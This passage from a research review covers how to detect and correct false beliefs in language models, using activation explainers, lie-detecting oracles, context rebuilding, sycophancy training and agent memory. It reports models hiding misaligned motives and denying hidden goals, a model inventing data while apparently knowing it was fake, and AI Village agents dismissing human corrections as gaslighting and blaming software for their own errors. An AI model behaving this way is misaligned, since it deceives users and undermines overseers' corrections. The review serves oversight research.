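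A truth probe gives a verdict on one statement, but investigators often want to know why a model made it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a tool that describes internal activity in English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns the activity $h$ at a single point in the text into a short description. The other tries to recover the activity from the description alone, and its attempt is $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for bringing $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, and the researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

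$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activity. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means recovery no better than always guessing the average. The tools in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal information that is missing from a model's output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool and in under 3% without it, even when it had other ways of examining the model's internal activity.

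But the training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description that makes two claims, that the activity responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the first claim to recover the activity. The claim about the decision, which is the one that matters for telling a lie from a belief, could then be false without lowering the score.

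Many of the details are wrong. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions from four released versions of the tool with the text the models had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. In one case from a version they trained themselves, the text gave a singer's real name, but the description gave three different wrong names.

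The descriptions were still informative enough that another model, given only a description, could pick the correct continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. So a description's general subject deserves more weight than its details, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise. Neither group could check claims about the model's own reasoning, because there is no text to compare them with.

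Activation oracles are related tools that answer specific questions about a model's activity. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among their faults. They are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may infer what was in the original text and answer from that.

These oracles recover a limited amount of text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), an oracle for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.38 out of 1 on questions about the gist of a short text and 0.47 on questions about details. Zhao and colleagues raised both scores to about 0.6 by reconstructing the text first and having a separate model answer from the reconstruction, which also lets investigators see what the answer is based on.

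An oracle's accuracy as a lie detector varies widely between models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested one on eight models that denied having a hidden goal. With the threshold set so that 2% of honest answers triggered a false alarm, the oracle caught 6% of one model's lies and between 13% and 99% of the others'. At a 6% catch rate, a warning only triples the odds that the model is lying, and the absence of a warning barely changes them. At 99%, a warning multiplies the odds by about 50. Investigators who don't know how well the oracle works on the model they are studying can't tell how much weight to give the result.

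*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested four oracles on finding secret words that researchers had trained into other models. The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether their answers were right. Agreement among 20 answers was a much better guide, and when the researchers could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still.

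Bazzani and Mossing tested the description tool on two questions relevant to diagnosis. The first was whether a model knew it was making something up. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented the missing information without saying so. Some descriptions of the model's activity mentioned "mock" or "fake" records, which suggests that it knew. Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts contained such signs. These signs are good evidence against a sincere belief, although results varied a lot between training runs of the description tool.

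The second question was whether the misleading mark had caused a wrong answer. Here the descriptions improved early in training and then stopped, whatever the researchers changed. The researchers suspect that a model's activity contains little information about what it would have done in other circumstances. If so, investigators who want to know whether a user's opinion caused an error should remove the opinion and ask again, rather than examine the model's activity.

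### No answer key

Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers check these tools by changing something that should change the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's suspicion that it was being tested. The tool detected signs of suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Steering the model towards or away from the suspicion also changed the readings as expected.

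Šekrst and Geld object that a pattern that only registered artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. Researchers could test for this by comparing a clumsy request that the model has good reason to think is real with a realistic one openly labelled as a test. Truth probes have the same problem.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a follow-up question can prompt a model to draw new inferences, as the questions to Mythos 5 may have done. The wording of a question matters too, since Anthropic found that Claude often answered differently when asked "What's going on?" than when asked whether it was connected to the real internet. Investigators can reduce these effects by starting with open questions and using a new copy of the transcript for each question.

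Researchers could validate the whole procedure on cases with known causes. They could train some models on a false claim, instruct others to lie about it or play a character who believes it, and test whether investigators who don't know which is which can tell them apart. Success would be encouraging, but work by Minder and colleagues suggests that planted beliefs can be unusually easy to detect.

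Even a validated procedure would depend on its first step, establishing the facts. A model that correctly believes lithium-ion batteries shouldn't be charged in the cold would also restate that belief in new words, keep it whatever the user's opinion, reject a forged manual that contradicted it, and set the chargers accordingly. If the investigators mistakenly thought the belief was false, every later test would seem to confirm that the model had an entrenched false belief.

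## What loosens a false belief once a model holds it?

If a false belief exists only in a model's context, the most reliable remedy is to delete the text that sustains it. Deleting context doesn't help if the belief is in the model's weights or in an agent's saved notes.

### Telling the model to correct itself

A reminder to be accurate tends to wear off. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) interrupted conversations in which a model was affirming a simulated user's delusional claims. Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or asked it to assess its own conduct. Each message made the model push back, but within a few turns it was affirming the claims again. The model had the knowledge to reject the claims, since it criticised them correctly when given them on their own. The samples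 were small, and most of the tests used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

Longer reasoning also does little to loosen implanted beliefs. Good evidence can loosen a false belief even while the misleading text stays in the context. It did so in Shnaidman's experiment, though that was a best case because the evidence came from the answer key.

### Removing or rebuilding the context

Starting a new conversation discards useful text as well as mistakes. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) tests a less drastic remedy. A separate model writes a description of the task from the user's messages alone, then checks the assistant's earlier work against that description. If it finds a problem, it replaces the conversation with the description and a restatement of any work it judged correct.

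The researchers tried this on 107 database questions, with a simulated user who revealed the details of each question a piece at a time:

| What the assistant saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary of the conversation | 47.7% to 53.3% |
| The user's messages only | 69.2% |
| The rebuilt context | 75.7% |

The summaries probably didn't help because they faithfully preserved the assistant's mistakes. When it wasn't told to look for errors, the summarising model flagged none in 340 summaries. The neutral summaries in Shnaidman's experiment worked much better. They left out the user's arguments and included an instruction not to treat any user claim as verified.

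Deleting the assistant's messages can do more harm than good when later steps depend on them. In a test where an agent had to fix customers' phone problems, its diagnostic results appeared only in its own messages. Without those messages, three models failed all 170 scored runs, mostly by repeating the same checks until they ran out of steps. They succeeded in 68% to 79% of runs with the whole conversation, and in 58% to 72% with a rebuilt context.

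Rebuilding the context doesn't remove errors precisely either. When the researchers planted a false statement and a true one in the assistant's messages, rebuilding removed the false one in 123 of 126 conversations, but it usually removed the true one too.

### Asking a second model

A second model can catch a mistake that the first model keeps missing, but the first model's words can mislead it too. In the same study, the second model's job was to describe the task to the assistant. When the researchers let it see the assistant's replies, accuracy on maths problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% the assistant achieved alone. Telling the second model to rely only on the user's request didn't close the gap. The drop was just as clear for code, from 53% to 11%, though these were all single runs on small sets of difficult questions.

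It therefore helps to have a model review its work outside the original conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a model reviewed finished work better in a fresh session than when it reviewed the work twice in the session that produced it. The two sets of reviews were also in different languages, which may explain some of the difference.

But a reviewer who sees only the finished work can't tell what is missing from it. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested reviewers on 47 software designs, each with three agreed decisions left out. Fresh reviewers who could also read the conversation behind a design found about one more of the three missing decisions than those who couldn't. Both groups did about equally well at finding defects visible in the document.

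The choice of reviewer also matters. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own answers caught the most errors, but only because it objected so often. It rejected 35% of the correct answers, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different family of models. Its false alarms did little damage, because the model revising the answers kept 15 of the 18 correct ones that the reviewer had rejected and changed the other three to wrong answers.

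### Limiting drift inside the model

Activation capping, the method that Lu and colleagues use to keep a model close to its assistant persona, leaves the context alone and changes the model's internal activity. If $h$ is the activity at one layer, $v$ is the assistant direction (with length 1) and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed, the capped activity is:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot v)\, v$$

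If $\tau$ is 10, capping raises a measurement of 7 along the assistant direction to 10 and leaves a measurement of 12 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of measurements from a large collection of responses by the usual assistant and other characters. They had to cap several layers at once to see a useful effect.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that values of the limit $\tau$ set on English text don't transfer to other languages. If the model's normal activity in another language is below the English limit, capping would alter its ordinary answers. If its normal activity is far above that limit, the model could drift a long way before capping had any effect.

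Capping should help most when a false belief belongs to a character the model has drifted into playing. It protects less against mistakes the assistant makes in its usual persona, such as misreading a task.

### When the belief is in the weights

Search results made the models trained by Slocum and colleagues drop many of their implanted claims. But a document in the context doesn't change the weights, so we should expect the false beliefs to return in the next conversation.

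Evidence doesn't always correct a false belief, even within one conversation. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a reference note after each wrong answer. The notes corrected 80% to 87% of the errors on fact-checking questions, but only 7% to 17% on questions about common misconceptions.

Misconceptions may be harder to correct because models have read them so often. The notes may also explain the difference, since the fact-checking notes settled the question, while the others came from Wikipedia pages that may not have addressed the misconception directly. The apparent source also mattered, as the models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer of their errors on average when Ma and colleagues presented the same text as the user's opinion.

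A lasting remedy has to change the model's weights. Developers could train the model on documents that state the truth, but it is unclear how much of a deeply implanted belief this would remove. They can also train it to respond better to challenges in general, though this kind of training can have a serious side effect. Anthropic reduced biased reasoning in a similar way, by rewarding a model for accepting failure.

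### Too stubborn or too pliable

A model will abandon true beliefs if it gives in to every challenge and keep false ones if it resists them all. Ma and colleagues measured both errors by challenging right answers with a bare objection, such as "Are you sure?" along with a wrong answer, and wrong answers with real evidence.

They then trained the models on pairs of better and worse replies. Some pairs taught a model to keep a right answer under pressure, and others taught it to correct a wrong answer when it saw evidence. Training only on the first kind made models yield to pressure less often in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, it also made the model worse at using evidence from at least one kind of source.

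The results for Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking questions show how little such training can achieve. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and, at its measured accuracy, gets 626 right and 374 wrong. A user then objects to every right answer without evidence and gives good evidence against every wrong one.

| Version of the model | True answers it abandons | False answers it keeps | Wrong answers at the end |
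|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 571 | 75 | 646 |
| Trained to resist pressure | 365 | 276 | 641 |
| Trained to resist pressure and use evidence | 406 | 72 | 478 |

Training against pressure makes the model keep about 200 more true answers but also about 200 more false ones, so the total number of correct answers hardly changes. Someone who measured only sycophancy would call it a success. Training on both kinds of example does much better here. These totals are approximate, because Ma and colleagues measured the starting rates and the changes on different questions, and the example ignores any effect of training on the model's first answers.

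A model that never changed its answers would end with 374 wrong, fewer than any version in the table, but no evidence could correct those 374. Refusing to change also keeps errors low only if the model is usually right to begin with. On questions about obscure people and works, the same Llama model was right only 35% of the time, so refusing to change would leave it with about 650 wrong answers out of 1,000.

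In seven of the 16 combinations, training on both kinds of example failed to improve the models in both respects. Ma and colleagues think this is because yielding to pressure and responding to evidence depend on many of the same internal components. They tried steering the models with a direction for one behaviour after subtracting the part it shared with the other. This made the models modestly more selective about when to change an answer, though the gains varied between models.

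### Notes that bring the belief back

Saved notes can restore a false belief after a restart. In the AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents pursue shared goals for weeks, each agent decides after 40 actions what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it, and the next session begins with the summary in its context. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how doubts and reasons can drop out of these summaries while the conclusions remain. The restarted agent then has the belief but lacks the information that might have made it doubtful.

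Even after being corrected, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AI Village went back to blaming software bugs for failures that were mostly its own mistakes. According to AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, staff persuaded it that it was mostly failing to click buttons, but it later convinced the whole village that the computers were malfunctioning. Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, report that after the project's director corrected it, its memory described its catalogue of bugs as "flawed constructs", but it later dropped out of a chess tournament over what it called "game-breaking bugs". These accounts are informal and don't show whether the relapses came from its notes or from a general habit of blaming the software.

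Notes can also turn a correction into support for the belief. Kozobarich describes agents who spent a day looking for a document they had invented. When humans told them it didn't exist, they took this as gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote a history of the village that praised them for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements". An agent that reads this history inherits both the false belief and a reason to reject the next correction.

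False notes in an AI system's memory often begin as unconfirmed suggestions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two agent systems for suggestions that the user had never acknowledged. Of the suggestions they saved, the systems recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information. One system also kept the old value in 27% to 47% of cases where the user had revised it.

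Later observations don't always correct a false entry in an agent's memory. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent was actually in the kitchen and could see that the pot was empty. It corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot through several updates, and later it got its location wrong again.

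Google's report on its model *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same problem during a game of Pokémon. The model fixated on finding tea, an item that exists only in later remakes of the game. According to the report, once misinformation had entered the model's goals and summaries, it could take "a very long time to undo".

A false note can prevent the agent from finding the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an online service that fails to respond several times. If the agent notes that the service has failed, it avoids the service in later sessions and never learns that the problem was temporary. The paper proposes storing several explanations with their probabilities, so that the agent has a reason to try again.

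Deleting a corrupted record only partly solves the problem. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents that had a correct record, a corrupted one or none. Removing the corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agents without information they needed for the task. An agent therefore needs a replacement that someone or something has checked.

### Which factor does each remedy address?

In the two-factor account, deleting misleading text and correcting a false note both act on the first factor, the input that suggests the false idea. Training a model to respond better to challenges acts on the second factor, the model's evaluation of beliefs. A fresh reviewer can do that evaluation instead. Outside evidence doesn't remove the misleading input, so it works only if the model can still evaluate evidence. Activation capping could act on either factor, because a model that has drifted into another character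 may both produce strange ideas and stop objecting to them.

None of these studies was designed to test the two factors separately, though Shnaidman's comes closest. Asking the models to check their answers rarely restored normal behaviour, while deleting the conversation always did. But deletion removed the models' own wrong answers along with the user's claims, so it removed the belief as well as its source. The models could also use trusted evidence when they had it, so they still had some ability to evaluate beliefs.

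A better test would remove the user's false claims but leave the model's own later statements of the belief. Researchers could then give the same evidence against the belief to an ordinary model and to a copy with extra training in using evidence. If both dropped the belief, the user's claims had probably been sustaining it. If only the copy with extra training dropped it, the problem was more likely how the ordinary model evaluates evidence, as Coltheart and colleagues believe is true of people with delusions.
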